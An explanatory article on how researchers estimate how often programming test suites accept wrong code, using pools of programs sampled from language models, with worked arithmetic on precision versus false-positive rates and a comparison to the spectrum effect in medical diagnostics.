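# Using wrong programs written by language models to measure how often a test suite accepts incorrect code

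## Test suites as classifiers of right and wrong programs

A test suite for a programming problem consists of inputs, the expected output for each input, and an output checker that compares a program's output with the expected output. The suite accepts a program that passes every test and rejects any other. Language model researchers use these suites in benchmarks and in reinforcement learning. A benchmark score is usually the share of problems on which a model's program passes the suite. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model to repeat what earned a reward, programs that pass the suite earn the reward.

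A test suite covers only some of the possible inputs, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong. To measure how often this happens, one can sample many programs from language models, have a trusted judge label each one as correct or wrong, run the suite on all of them, and count the wrong ones it accepts. The labelled collection is called the pool, and the suite's false-positive rate on that pool is the share of the pool's wrong programs that the suite accepts.

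### Contest problems and online judges

Much of this research uses problems from programming contests, where "wrong" has a precise meaning. A contest problem gives a task, the format and maximum size of the input, limits on time and memory, and one or more example tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) reproduces a typical problem, Backspace. Someone types a string letter by letter but may press the Backspace key in place of any letter, and the program must determine whether the result can equal a second string. For example, "ababa" can become "ba" but not "bb". The strings can be up to 100,000 letters long, and the program has two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory.

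A program that tries every combination of keypresses gives only correct answers, but it counts as wrong because it is too slow. It needs 32 attempts for "ababa" and would take far too long on the longest strings.

Contestants submit their programs to an online judge, a website that runs each program on hidden tests and reports whether it passed, though not always what went wrong. The hidden tests include edge cases and large inputs that the examples leave out. Codeforces and AtCoder are two of the largest judges. Codeforces had more than 500,000 active users and held weekly contests when Li and colleagues wrote. AtCoder sets problems in Japanese and English.

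For most problems, the output checker compares the program's output with the expected output as strings. This doesn't work when a problem has several right answers. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of topological sorting, which means ordering items when some must come before others. With *n* items there can be as many as *n*! valid orders, too many to store, so the checker has to be a small program that verifies the proposed order. Such a checker is usually called a *special judge*. Half the problems in *CodeHacker* (2026), a study of test generation, need one.

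Checkers matter even for trivial tasks. One AtCoder problem is to divide one integer by another with an error of at most 0.001. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) shows a correct program that prints ten decimal places and fails the tests in TACO, a public dataset, because TACO compares outputs as strings. Of the 26,600 problems in the paper's own dataset, HardTests, 25.4% need a special checker.

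### Why public datasets write their own tests

For most problems, nobody outside the contest site has the official test suite, which would be the obvious one to use. *VeriContest* (2026) notes that neither Codeforces nor LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, releases its hidden tests. AtCoder no longer publishes its tests, and He and colleagues worked from a partial archive that someone had kept on GitHub.

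Codeforces shows tests on its result pages once a contest is over, but Li and colleagues found that it truncates tests longer than about 400 characters. Scrapers therefore miss the large inputs that expose slow programs, such as a string of 100,000 letters for Backspace.

Researchers can still submit a program to the judge and read the verdict. That works for labelling a pool. It is far too slow to supply rewards during training, where a model produces many programs for every problem, so public datasets make substitutes for the official tests, in different ways:

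- CodeContests, the dataset that Li and colleagues released, adds tests by mutating existing inputs: changing a number by one, say, or swapping characters. It keeps a mutated input only if 30 correct programs all give the same output on it.
- TACO has a language model write test inputs directly, which keeps them small, since a model cannot type out a graph with a million vertices.
- HardTests and CodeContests+ have a language model write *generator programs*, which can produce inputs of any size, and *validators*, which check that an input obeys the rules of the problem.

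Home-made tests can have flaws that go unnoticed for years. Wang and colleagues used validators written by a language model to check the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, and only 67.1% passed. According to these validators, the rest broke a rule that the problem statement sets for its inputs. Official suites are better, but they also accept some wrong programs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted and confirmed that 589 were wrong.

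### Four outcomes and four rates

He and colleagues treat a test suite as a yes/no classifier, where "positive" means that the program passes every test. A labelling oracle, which may be an online judge, a set of official tests or a human reader, determines whether the program is actually correct. Together, the two results place each program in one of four cells. The counts here are invented, for a pool of 1,000 programs.

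| | Suite accepts | Suite rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 190 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Wrong program | 80 (false positives) | 720 (true negatives) | 800 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Four rates come out of this table:

- **False-positive rate**: the share of wrong programs that the suite accepts, 80/800 = 10%.
- **True negative rate**: the share of wrong programs that the suite rejects, 720/800 = 90%. It is one minus the false-positive rate.
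- **Recall**, or true positive rate: the share of correct programs that the suite accepts, 190/200 = 95%.
- **Precision**: the share of accepted programs that are correct, 190/270 = 70.4%.

The first three rates each use a single row of the table, while precision uses a column and so depends on the ratio of correct to incorrect programs in the pool. If the pool had contained twice as many correct programs and the suite had accepted the same fraction of each kind, precision would have risen and the other three rates would not have changed.

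The false-positive rate matters because both uses of a suite treat "accepted" as "correct". In the invented pool, the suite accepts 27% of the programs although only 20% are correct, so a benchmark would overstate the model's ability by seven percentage points. The overstatement is worse for a weak model. If only 2% of the programs were correct and the suite's error rates stayed the same, it would accept 11.7%, nearly six times the true figure. In training, each false positive gives a wrong program full reward, so the model learns from it as if it were correct.

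A low false-positive rate means little without recall, the share of correct programs that the suite accepts, because a suite that rejects every program has a false-positive rate of zero. Suites often reject correct programs too. Wang and colleagues took up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect human submissions for each of 10,166 problems and ran the CodeContests tests on them. For more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the incorrect submissions but accepted at most 10% of the correct ones. The causes were invalid inputs and the lack of special checkers. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling from language models, found the same defect on a smaller scale. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, some of the solutions that the dataset lists as correct fail its own tests.

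The term "false positive rate" can also mislead. Li and colleagues report a "false positive rate" of 60% for APPS, an older dataset, 30% for HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, and 4% for CodeContests. These figures are the shares of *accepted* programs that were wrong, or one minus precision. They don't directly measure the share of wrong programs that the suites accept. The researchers picked 50 problems that a fairly small model of theirs had solved according to the tests, and read one accepted program for each. The 4% doesn't count slow programs as wrong. Counting them raises the CodeContests figure to 46%, so its precision in that sample was about 54% by the definitions above.

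### From precision to the false-positive rate

Some studies report precision and recall, while others report true positive and true negative rates, so comparing their results requires a conversion. Let P be precision, R recall, and c the share of correct programs in a pool of N programs.

1. The pool has cN correct programs, and the suite accepts a share R of them, so there are RcN true positives.
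2. Among accepted programs, the ratio of wrong to correct is (1 − P)/P. The number of false positives is therefore RcN × (1 − P)/P.
3. The pool has (1 − c)N wrong programs. Dividing the false positives by this number gives the rate.

**False-positive rate = R × (1 − P)/P × c/(1 − c)**

With the invented counts, this is 0.95 × 80/190 × 200/800 = 0.10, as it should be. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the same relation, solved for precision, for any yes/no classifier.

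The last factor, c/(1 − c), is awkward because it depends on the problems and on how good the source model (the language model that wrote the programs) is, not on the suite. Suppose three source models each write 1,000 programs for the same problems, and the suite accepts 95% of the correct programs and 10% of the wrong ones from each model.

| Correct programs in the pool | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | False-positive rate | Precision |
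|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 19 | 98 | 10% | 16.2% |
| 200 (20%) | 190 | 80 | 10% | 70.4% |
| 800 (80%) | 760 | 20 | 10% | 97.4% |

Precision climbs from 16% to 97% and the suite has not improved at all. A reader who saw only the last column might conclude that the suite is useless on the first model's programs and nearly flawless on the third's. (A constant false-positive rate is a simplification, since different models make different mistakes.)

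This effect is well known in statistics, but clean measurements of it are rare because people who filter data seldom know which of the accepted items were bad. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) reports one from finance. It examined a detector that looked for economic announcements by scanning stock-index futures for sudden price moves, and official calendars showed which detections were real. Real announcements made up 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the three sets of candidate dates tested, and the detector's precision was 100%, 91% and 18.3%, respectively.

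Based on the first two sets, one would have expected the detector's precision on the third to be about 95%, but it was 18.3%. A calculation from the detector's false-positive rate, its recall on the third set and the share of real announcements there gave 17.7%. The formula is plain arithmetic, so this close match doesn't test it. The gap between the expected and measured precision shows how far off a precision figure can be when applied to a new pool.

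Their first set contained no false candidates, so it could not be used to measure the false-positive rate. Pools of programs have a similar problem when the source model is strong and the problems are easy. If 98% of the programs are correct, a suite that accepts half of all wrong programs and has 95% recall still has a precision of 98.9%. When a model solves nothing, precision is zero for any suite that accepts at least one program. The false-positive rate is still defined in that case, but it can't be calculated from precision and has to be counted directly.

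Between the extremes, the conversion is only as accurate as the value of c used in it. Someone who believed that 25% of the programs in the invented pool were correct, when the true figure was 20%, would compute a false-positive rate of 13.3% instead of 10%.

Comparing two suites does not require c. If both suites ran on the same pool, the factor c/(1 − c) is the same for both and cancels in the ratio of their false-positive rates, leaving R × (1 − P)/P for each suite. The HardTests study sampled ten programs per problem from each of three models. HardTests and TACO differ most on the hardest problems with programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the smallest of the models. For these programs, He and colleagues report a precision of 17.83% and a recall of 90% for TACO's tests, against 55.88% and 95% for HardTests. The false-positive rates are therefore 4.15 times c/(1 − c) for TACO and 0.75 times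 the same unknown factor for HardTests.

So TACO's tests accepted wrong programs about five and a half times as often, provided that both pairs of figures come from the same labelled programs. The ratio of the two precisions is only about three, so treating it as the ratio of false-positive rates would understate the difference between the suites. The calculation has to use one difficulty level at a time, because the study's "average" precision is a plain mean over four levels, each with its own c, and c does not cancel in such a mean. Calculating the two false-positive rates themselves requires the value of c for that pool of programs.

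## How a pool of wrong programs is drawn from language models

Before researchers label programs, they have to choose problems, source models and sampling settings. These choices largely determine which wrong programs are in the pool, and so how hard they are to catch. The HardTests study by He and colleagues gives nearly all of its settings, so it is easy to follow from these choices to the final count.

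### Problems, source models and sampling

To compare HardTests with CodeContests and TACO, He and colleagues chose 1,253 problems that appear in both HardTests and TACO. Of these, 600 come from Codeforces, 150 at each of four difficulty levels, and also appear in CodeContests. The other 653 come from AtCoder. CodeContests has almost no AtCoder problems, so the researchers made tests for these with their own version of its mutation procedure. The "CodeContests" results on AtCoder problems therefore measure this re-implementation, not the published dataset.

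The selection also leaves out every problem on which the HardTests method failed, so the measured rates don't cover those problems. The method produced tests for 81.9% of the 32,500 problems the team tried. For some of the rest, it generated no valid inputs, and for others, the supposedly correct human-written programs were all wrong.

The programs came from three source models, all from 2024. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct are open models specialised in code, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o is a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Each model wrote ten programs for every problem, making 12,530 per model and 37,590 altogether.

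A language model writes a program one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sampling software draws one at random. He and colleagues used two settings that control this draw:

- **Temperature 0.7.** The software raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Values below 1 favour the likelier tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.7 turns these into about 88% and 12%.
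- **Top-p 0.95.** The software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95%, and discards the others.

With these settings the ten programs for a problem usually differ, but they stay fairly close to what the model would write most often.

### Labelling the programs and running the suite

The researchers labeled programs for AtCoder problems using an archive of official tests, and programs for Codeforces problems using the judge's verdicts. They then ran the test suites on the same programs.

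Running a test suite takes little compute. HardTests has 39 tests per problem on average, and He and colleagues report that checking a program takes 5.1 seconds on one processor when the run stops at the first failed test. At that speed, the whole pool would take about 53 processor-hours. Labelling was slower because the team submitted the Codeforces programs to the website by hand.

HardTests contains four kinds of test input, all of which GPT-4o helped to make:

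- *LLMGen* inputs come directly from the model. It writes ten inputs similar to the examples in the problem statement, each no longer than 300 characters.
- *RPGen* inputs come from a Python function that the model writes. The function returns a random input within the limits of the problem, and the researchers run it 20 times.
- *SPGen* replaces RPGen when the answers fall into categories such as Yes and No. Random inputs may nearly always have the same answer, so the model writes a separate function for each category, and each function runs ten times.
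- *HackGen* inputs target particular mistakes. The model first describes flawed programs that someone might write, for example a brute-force search, then the situations in which they would fail. It writes a function for each situation, and each function runs ten times.

Up to eight human-written programs supply the expected outputs, and the tests enter the dataset only if two of these programs give the same output on more than 90% of the inputs.

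He and colleagues also ran parts of the suite separately, which shows how much each kind of input contributes. On the hardest problems, with programs from the 7B model, recall was 95% for LLMGen alone, LLMGen with RPGen or SPGen, and the full suite. Each therefore accepted about the same number of correct programs, and only the number of wrong ones changed. The reported precisions imply that LLMGen alone accepted about 11.5 wrong programs for every correct one. Adding RPGen or SPGen cut this to 1.1, and then adding HackGen to complete the suite cut it to 0.8.

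### Two slow programs that small tests accept

Much of this improvement has to do with slow programs, and the study works through two of them.

The first problem, listed in the paper as AtCoder ABC117C, is to find the sum, modulo 1,000,000,007, of the products of all pairs in a list of up to 200,000 integers. For the integers 1, 2 and 3, the answer is 1×2 + 1×3 + 2×3 = 11. A shortcut is to square the sum, subtract the sum of the squares and halve the result: (36 − 14)/2 = 11. This takes a single pass through the list.

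Qwen2.5-Coder-7B instead wrote two nested loops that multiply every pair. The program gives the right answers, but *N* integers make *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, or about 20 billion for the longest list. It failed AtCoder's official tests because it was too slow.

The program passed TACO's tests and the LLMGen inputs. An input of 300 characters can hold roughly 150 one-digit integers, which make only about 11,000 pairs, and a computer can process those almost instantly. The program failed on the RPGen inputs. A list of 100,000 integers has about 5 billion pairs, and the RPGen generator picks a length at random between 2 and 200,000, so the chance that 20 such lists all have fewer than 100,000 integers is about one in a million.

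A large input alone doesn't expose the second program. In AtCoder ABC139C, up to 100,000 squares of various heights are in a row. You start on any square and keep moving right as long as the next square is no higher than the current one. The task is to find the most moves you can make. A fast program goes through the row once, counting moves and resetting the count whenever the next square is higher. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B wrote a program that simulates the moves from every starting square.

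This is fast on random heights because nearly every simulation stops within a few moves. Making at least *k* moves requires *k* + 1 heights in descending order, which has probability 1/(*k* + 1)!. Adding up these probabilities gives an average of about 0.72 moves per starting square, so the program makes about 170,000 comparisons for 100,000 squares. The RPGen inputs for this problem have random heights, and the program passed them all.

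If the heights fall along the whole row, each simulation runs to the end and the program makes about 5 billion comparisons. HackGen produced three generators for this problem, with falling, rising and alternating heights. The falling heights made the program exceed the time limit, but rising heights would not have, since every simulation stops at its first comparison.

So the second program is a false positive for TACO and for HardTests without HackGen, but a true negative for the full HardTests suite. If the labelling oracle had not checked running time, neither program would have counted as wrong.

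He and colleagues compared their tests, HardTests, with those of SymPrompt, a method that tries to make tests reach as much of a program's code as possible. They used 163 programs that GPT-4o had written for 38 problems, and 36 of the programs were slow. HardTests rejected all 36, while SymPrompt's tests caused no timeouts. However, large inputs can also make correct programs time out. On one problem about paths in a tree, HardTests rejected three slow programs but also timed out the only correct one.

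### Starting from wrong programs or from accepted ones

The last step is counting, and two different designs for it often share a name. In the first, researchers label both the programs that the suite rejects and those it accepts, so they can calculate the false-positive rate.

The second design is to take programs that a suite has already accepted and check how many are wrong. This saves a lot of labelling, but it gives the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is one minus precision. The calculation leaves out the wrong programs that the suite rejected.

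The HardTests pool follows the first design, although the paper reports its main results as precision and recall. It reports false-positive rates directly for another experiment, on test suites made without a known correct program. For each problem, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten small edge-case inputs, one input of maximum size, and a brute-force program to supply the expected outputs. A program passes the maximum-size test if it prints any output before the time limit. On 165 AtCoder problems with 50 sample solutions each, these suites accepted 17.67% of the wrong programs and rejected 2.19% of the correct ones. Suites from AceCoder, a method in which the model writes inputs and outputs together, accepted 32.49% of the wrong programs.

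Li and colleagues used the second design for their 2022 estimate for CodeContests, since the 50 programs behind each figure had all passed the tests. Their model, AlphaCode, had made up to a million attempts at each problem. With only the tests scraped from Codeforces, about 12 per problem, 62% of the accepted programs gave wrong answers. With generated tests added, for a total of about 204 per problem, 4% did.

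The added tests may not account for the whole fall, because the team also removed problems with poor coverage. It kept only those with at least five hidden or generated tests and at least two different expected outputs, so that a program couldn't pass by always printing "NO". Each rate also comes from only 50 programs, so 62% is 31 programs and 4% is two. The drop is far too large to be chance, but the 4% is a rough figure, with a standard 95% interval of about 1% to 13.5%.

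With the scraped tests, 13 of the 50 accepted programs gave correct answers too slowly. With the improved tests, 21 did. The number rose because the improved tests removed so many programs with wrong answers that slow ones made up a larger share of those left. The rise therefore doesn't show that the improved tests were worse at catching slow programs. Relative to fully correct programs, slow ones became less common, going from 13 against six to 21 against 27.

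*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which measures how well models repair faulty programs, includes a more recent check of this kind. The benchmark has a model insert bugs into a correct reference program and asks other models to fix them. To measure how often a repaired program, or patch, passes the tests but is still wrong, the paper submitted 216 patches to LeetCode's judge, 24 from each of nine models. All of them had passed the tests but differed from the reference. LeetCode rejected four, or 1.85%. In a separate check, experienced programmers read 100 passing patches and found no errors.

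The benchmark's builders call the 1.85% a false-positive rate, but it too is the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose the tests accepted 216 patches, four of them wrong, and rejected another 90, all wrong. The false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong patches that the tests accept, would then be 4 out of 94, or 4.3%. If the tests had rejected only ten, it would be 4 out of 14, or 29%.

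The low figure is probably also partly due to the task. The benchmark's builders suggest that a patch starts from a nearly correct program, which leaves less room for new mistakes than when a model writes the whole program. The four rejected patches changed more unnecessary lines on average than the accepted ones, which fits this explanation, though the sample is small.

The table below shows how much the two measures can differ. It uses an invented pool of 10,000 programs and varies only the number of correct ones. In every case, the wrong share among accepted programs is AlphaCode's 4%, and the suite accepts 95% of the correct programs.

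| Correct programs in the pool | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong share among accepted | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 4 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 79 | 4% | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 198 | 4% | 4.0% |
| 9,000 | 8,550 | 356 | 4% | 35.6% |

A suite that catches almost every wrong program and one that misses more than a third of them could both produce the same 4%.

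AlphaCode's own samples were close to the top row. Li and colleagues report that about 99% of them failed even the example tests in the problem statement, so at most about 1% could have been correct. At that level, even the 62% for the scraped tests would correspond to a false-positive rate of under 2%. This conversion is rough because the 50 programs were one per problem, not a random draw from all accepted programs. Still, it would be wrong to conclude from the 62% and the 17.67% in the HardTests experiment that the scraped tests accept a larger share of wrong programs.

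*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of incorrect human submissions to CodeContests problems that pass all tests. Adding tests reduced the mean share from 8.27% to 2.11%. These figures are not comparable with AlphaCode's 4%, which is a share of accepted programs rather than incorrect ones.

### Pools built in 2026

The language models that HardTests drew programs from are now old. Several groups have since collected programs from newer models, though mostly for purposes other than measuring a test suite.

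CF-fresh is the closest to HardTests in purpose. Xie and colleagues built it to compare test suites written by coding agents with those from five other methods. It uses 41 Codeforces problems from contests held between March and June 2026, so they should not be in the training data of the model writing the tests. The pool consists of 63 model-written programs that pass the example tests but are wrong, and it excludes slow programs. All six methods face the same pool, as in the first design, so their rates can be compared directly. The agent's suites, cut to 50 random inputs per problem, rejected 95.2% of the pool, for a false-positive rate of 4.8%, or about three programs. One program more or less would change the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

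Keeping only wrong programs that pass the example tests makes the pool harder for a test suite to reject. This filter would have excluded most of AlphaCode's samples. A 4.8% acceptance rate on CF-fresh is therefore a better result than 4.8% on a pool that includes every failed attempt. However, excluding slow programs makes the pool easier for any suite that is bad at catching them.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, used much stronger source models. Their pool, USACO-Judge, has 900 C++ programs for 39 problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad, which publishes its official tests. The programs come from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and from five human competitors. The pool is for testing *code judges*, models that read a program and predict whether it is correct, but one could also run a test suite on it.

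The pool has two wrong programs for every correct one, and problems in the same difficulty tier have the same number of programs. The wrong programs are divided by official score into roughly equal groups, ranging from programs that fail most official tests to near misses. Within each group, the researchers picked programs with different structures and running times to avoid many copies of one solution.

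This makes the pool varied, but a suite's false-positive rate on it would not estimate how often the suite accepts wrong programs from those models, because near misses, which are the most likely to be accepted, have a fixed quota however often the models produce them. The easier problems had too few near misses to fill the quota, so the researchers used more programs from the next group down. Precision would depend on the choice to include one correct program for every two wrong ones.

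*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) instead samples many programs for only three problems, all from the UVa online judge. It uses 14 models, four programming languages and five temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5, and requests 100 programs for each combination, so a model can contribute up to 2,000. The study drops programs that fail on every test input. Those are the easiest to catch, so dropping them would raise the false-positive rate of almost any suite. With so few problems, the result would also depend heavily on which ones were chosen.

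The models in all these pools were trying to solve the problem, but one can also ask a model to write wrong programs. *VeriContest* has a model write five plausible but flawed variants for each problem, and keeps a variant only if it passes some of the tests and fails others. It then uses the variants' wrong outputs to check formal descriptions of what a program should do. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* applies a similar filter to its inserted bugs, keeping a faulty program only if it fails the tests.

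The filter makes sense for those purposes, but the programs it keeps can't be used to measure the same tests. A false-positive rate should count flawed programs that pass every test, and the filter removes them. The tests would then have a false-positive rate of zero on the remaining programs, however weak the tests were. Another suite could still be run on these programs, but its rate would leave out every flawed program that the first suite had accepted.

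## Why one test suite has different false-positive rates on different pools

The make-up of a pool affects the false-positive rate because a test suite misses some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose we sort every wrong program in a pool into exactly one kind, such as slow programs, programs that crash and programs that print wrong answers. For each kind *i*, let *w*ᵢ be its share of the pool's wrong programs, and let *m*ᵢ, the miss rate, be the share of those programs that the suite accepts. With *n* kinds,

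**False-positive rate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ**

The weights add up to one, so the rate is a weighted average of the miss rates, and the pool sets the weights.

This calculation is exact for the pool that supplied the numbers. Predicting the rate on another pool requires assuming that each miss rate stays the same there, which is safer when each kind of wrong program is defined narrowly. For example, of the two slow AtCoder programs described above, large random inputs expose the one that multiplies every pair but not the one that simulates moves from every square. If a suite has only random inputs, its miss rate for slow programs therefore depends on which slow programs are in the pool.

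The HardTests study by He and colleagues shows how much the weights can vary. In it, 30.0% of the wrong programs from three models failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9% of wrong programs by human contestants. The human programs were written for a different set of problems, 800 from Codeforces, so the gap may not be due entirely to who wrote the programs.

Take an invented suite with small inputs that accepts 90% of slow programs and 10% of other wrong programs:

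- On the model mix, its rate is 0.300 × 0.90 + 0.700 × 0.10 = 34.0%.
- On the human mix, its rate is 0.149 × 0.90 + 0.851 × 0.10 = 21.9%.

With two kinds of wrong program, the gap between the pools' false-positive rates is the difference in their shares of slow programs times the difference between the suite's miss rates for the two kinds. Here that is 15.1 percentage points times 0.8, or 12.1 points. If the suite missed both kinds equally often, the mix would not affect the false-positive rate.

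### When the better suite depends on the pool

Now add an invented suite with large random inputs and few edge cases. It catches most slow programs but misses more of the others.

| | Slow programs accepted | Other wrong programs accepted | Rate on the model mix | Rate on the human mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-input suite | 90% | 10% | 34.0% | 21.9% |
| Large-input suite | 20% | 30% | 27.0% | 28.5% |

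The large-input suite has a lower false-positive rate than the small-input suite on the model mix, but a higher one on the human mix. The two suites have equal rates when slow programs make up 22.2% of the wrong programs. A researcher who tested on human submissions would pick the small-input suite, which accepts more of the models' wrong programs.

Two test suites can swap ranks between pools only if each is better than the other at catching some kind of error. If one suite has the lower miss rate for every kind, it also has the lower false-positive rate on any mix of those kinds, though the gap between the suites can still vary a great deal.

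The earlier comparison of HardTests with SymPrompt is an example of this. Only one set of counts for the 163 programs fits the precision and recall that He and colleagues report: 75 programs were correct and 88 were wrong, and SymPrompt's tests accepted 43 of the wrong ones while HardTests accepted three. If the 36 slow programs all gave right answers, SymPrompt's tests accepted all of them, because none timed out on those tests. SymPrompt's tests then accepted only seven of the other 52 wrong programs, and HardTests' three false positives are also among those 52.

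Slow programs made up 40.9% of the wrong ones in this pool, and the miss rates allow a projection to other mixes.

| Slow share of wrong programs | SymPrompt | HardTests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40.9% (as measured) | 48.9% | 3.4% | 14 |
| 30.0% | 39.4% | 4.0% | 10 |
| 14.9% | 26.4% | 4.9% | 5 |

HardTests has the lower false-positive rate throughout, but its advantage shrinks from a factor of 14 to a factor of five. The two rates also move in opposite directions, because slow programs are easier than the others for HardTests to catch but harder for SymPrompt. These counts are small. HardTests missed none of the 36 slow programs, but its true miss rate on them could still be up to about 8%, even if we treat the programs as independent.

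### How labelling can change the weights

The weights can also change after sampling, if researchers label only part of what they drew. For the Codeforces half of its main comparison, HardTests submitted 5% of the programs on problems where its own tests and those of TACO and CodeContests all gave the same results, and 50% of the programs on problems where the results conflicted. This made programs from the second group ten times as likely to enter the labelled pool.

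Suppose a suite accepts 2% of 900 wrong programs from undisputed problems and 40% of 100 wrong programs from disputed ones. Its false-positive rate on all 1,000 is 5.8%. The labelled sample would have 45 programs from undisputed problems and 50 from disputed ones, and the suite's rate on it would be 22%. Counting each program from an undisputed problem ten times would bring the rate back to 5.8%. He and colleagues computed precision and recall from the combined outcomes and describe no such correction.

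The separate results for AtCoder, where official tests could label every program, suggest that the pool matters in practice. On the hardest problems, with programs from the 7B model, TACO had a precision of 26% and a recall of 86.67%, while HardTests had a precision of 58.33% and a recall of 93.33%. These figures fit a pool with 15 correct programs in which TACO accepted 37 wrong programs and HardTests accepted 10, so TACO's false-positive rate was 3.7 times as high. On the combined pool, it was about 5.5 times as high.

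On Codeforces, TACO accepted roughly 46 wrong programs and HardTests accepted five, a ratio of about nine, calculated by subtracting the AtCoder counts from the combined ones. Some of this difference could be chance, since five is a small count, and the two sites set different problems. The sampling rule also pushes the ratio up, because the team left out most of the wrong programs that both suites accepted.

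### The spectrum effect in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. They measure a diagnostic test by its *sensitivity*, the share of people with a disease who test positive, and its *specificity*, the share of people without it who test negative. If having a bug corresponds to having the disease, a wrong program that the suite accepts is a missed case, and the suite's false-positive rate corresponds to one minus sensitivity. (Doctors call a missed case a false *negative*, because for them "positive" means that the test found the disease.)

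In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that studying too narrow a range of patients can make a test look better than it is. They thought that avoiding this and other biases might have prevented the early optimism and later disappointment about two tests, including one for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some tumours release.

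The variation in a test's performance between groups of patients is now called the *spectrum effect*. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains it with a continuous trait such as blood sugar. Someone has the disease if their true value is above a threshold, but the test measures the value with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people near the threshold. Sensitivity was 85% in a simulation with many people near the threshold and 98% in one with fewer. Prevalence was 20% in both, so it can't explain the difference.

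Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, found a similar gap in real patients. They analysed 1,781 women who had both a cervical smear test and a direct examination of the cervix, with a biopsy if the examination showed anything abnormal. Some had come for routine screening, and others had been referred after an earlier abnormal smear. When the people reading the smears did not know the patient's history, the test missed 25% of the disease in the screening group and 11% in the referral group.

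In the same data, the smear test's overall sensitivity is a weighted average of its sensitivities in two groups. The test detected 92% of cases in women who also tested positive for human papillomavirus, the cause of most cervical cancer, and 64% of cases in women who tested negative. About four-fifths of the diseased women were virus-positive, so the overall sensitivity was 86%. If only about one-fifth had been virus-positive, the same two rates would have given an overall sensitivity of 70%.

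*An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* argues that the usual definition of a medical test's sensitivity, the proportion of people with the disease who test positive, leaves out which population those people belong to. A false-positive rate for HardTests is similarly incomplete unless it specifies the pool of programs used to measure it.

UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* points out that medical studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately tend to get patients whose condition is more obvious than in ordinary practice. A pool full of programs that fail even the example tests is similarly too easy, since almost any suite rejects them.

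But anyone with access to a model can sample another thousand programs from it with the same prompt and settings, whereas a hospital can't produce another thousand patients with the same mix of illnesses as its last thousand. Researchers still have to label the programs, but they can sample them from the model whose programs the suite will judge, so they seldom have to settle for a pool that only loosely resembles the real one. They can also run a new suite on old programs, while retesting past patients is often impossible.

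The errors also have different causes. Those in the blood-sugar example come from measurement error, while a test suite misses a bug because none of its inputs trigger it. The suite usually gives the same verdict each time it runs on the same program, unless the program runs close to the time limit. A program that fails on very few inputs corresponds to a borderline patient.

### What a rate needs in order to predict anything

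The case for matching the pool to later use can be set out in four steps:

1. A false-positive rate is an average of miss rates, weighted by the mix of errors in the pool. This is arithmetic.
2. Suites miss some kinds of error far more often than others. SymPrompt's tests, which apparently accepted every slow program and about one in seven of the other wrong ones, are an example.
3. The mix of errors varies from one source of programs to another. The 30.0% and 14.9% are evidence of this, although some of the gap may come from the different problems.
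4. People use the rate to estimate how many wrong programs the suite will accept later, from some other source.

A suite's false-positive rate on a pool is a reliable guide to its rate on later programs only if both have roughly the same mix of errors and the suite misses each kind about as often in both. But even if the mix differs, as long as the kinds of error are the same, the rate must lie between the suite's lowest and highest miss rates for those kinds. A suite that misses at most 2% of every kind therefore has a rate of at most 2%. This makes a well-matched pool less important for an excellent suite than for a mediocre one, but showing that a suite is excellent takes enough examples of each kind of error.

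A large pool from many sources can still have the wrong mix of programs. With 1,000 wrong programs in the model mix, the small-input suite's measured rate would be 34%, give or take about three percentage points. With 100,000, the margin would be about 0.3 points. The larger pool gives a more precise estimate, but 34% is still the wrong rate for someone whose programs have the human mix.

Mixing sources doesn't fix this either. A pool with equal numbers of wrong programs from the model and human mixes would have 22.45% slow programs. On that pool, the small-input suite would have a false-positive rate of 28.0% and the large-input suite 27.8%. These rates are nearly equal even though each suite is clearly better on one of the two sources.

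"Equal" mixing is also ambiguous, because models that write the same number of programs can contribute different numbers of wrong ones. If three models write 1,000 programs each and get 20, 200 and 800 right, as in the invented example earlier, the pool has 1,980 wrong programs. The weakest model wrote about half of them and the strongest about a tenth, so the pooled rate depends most on the weakest model.

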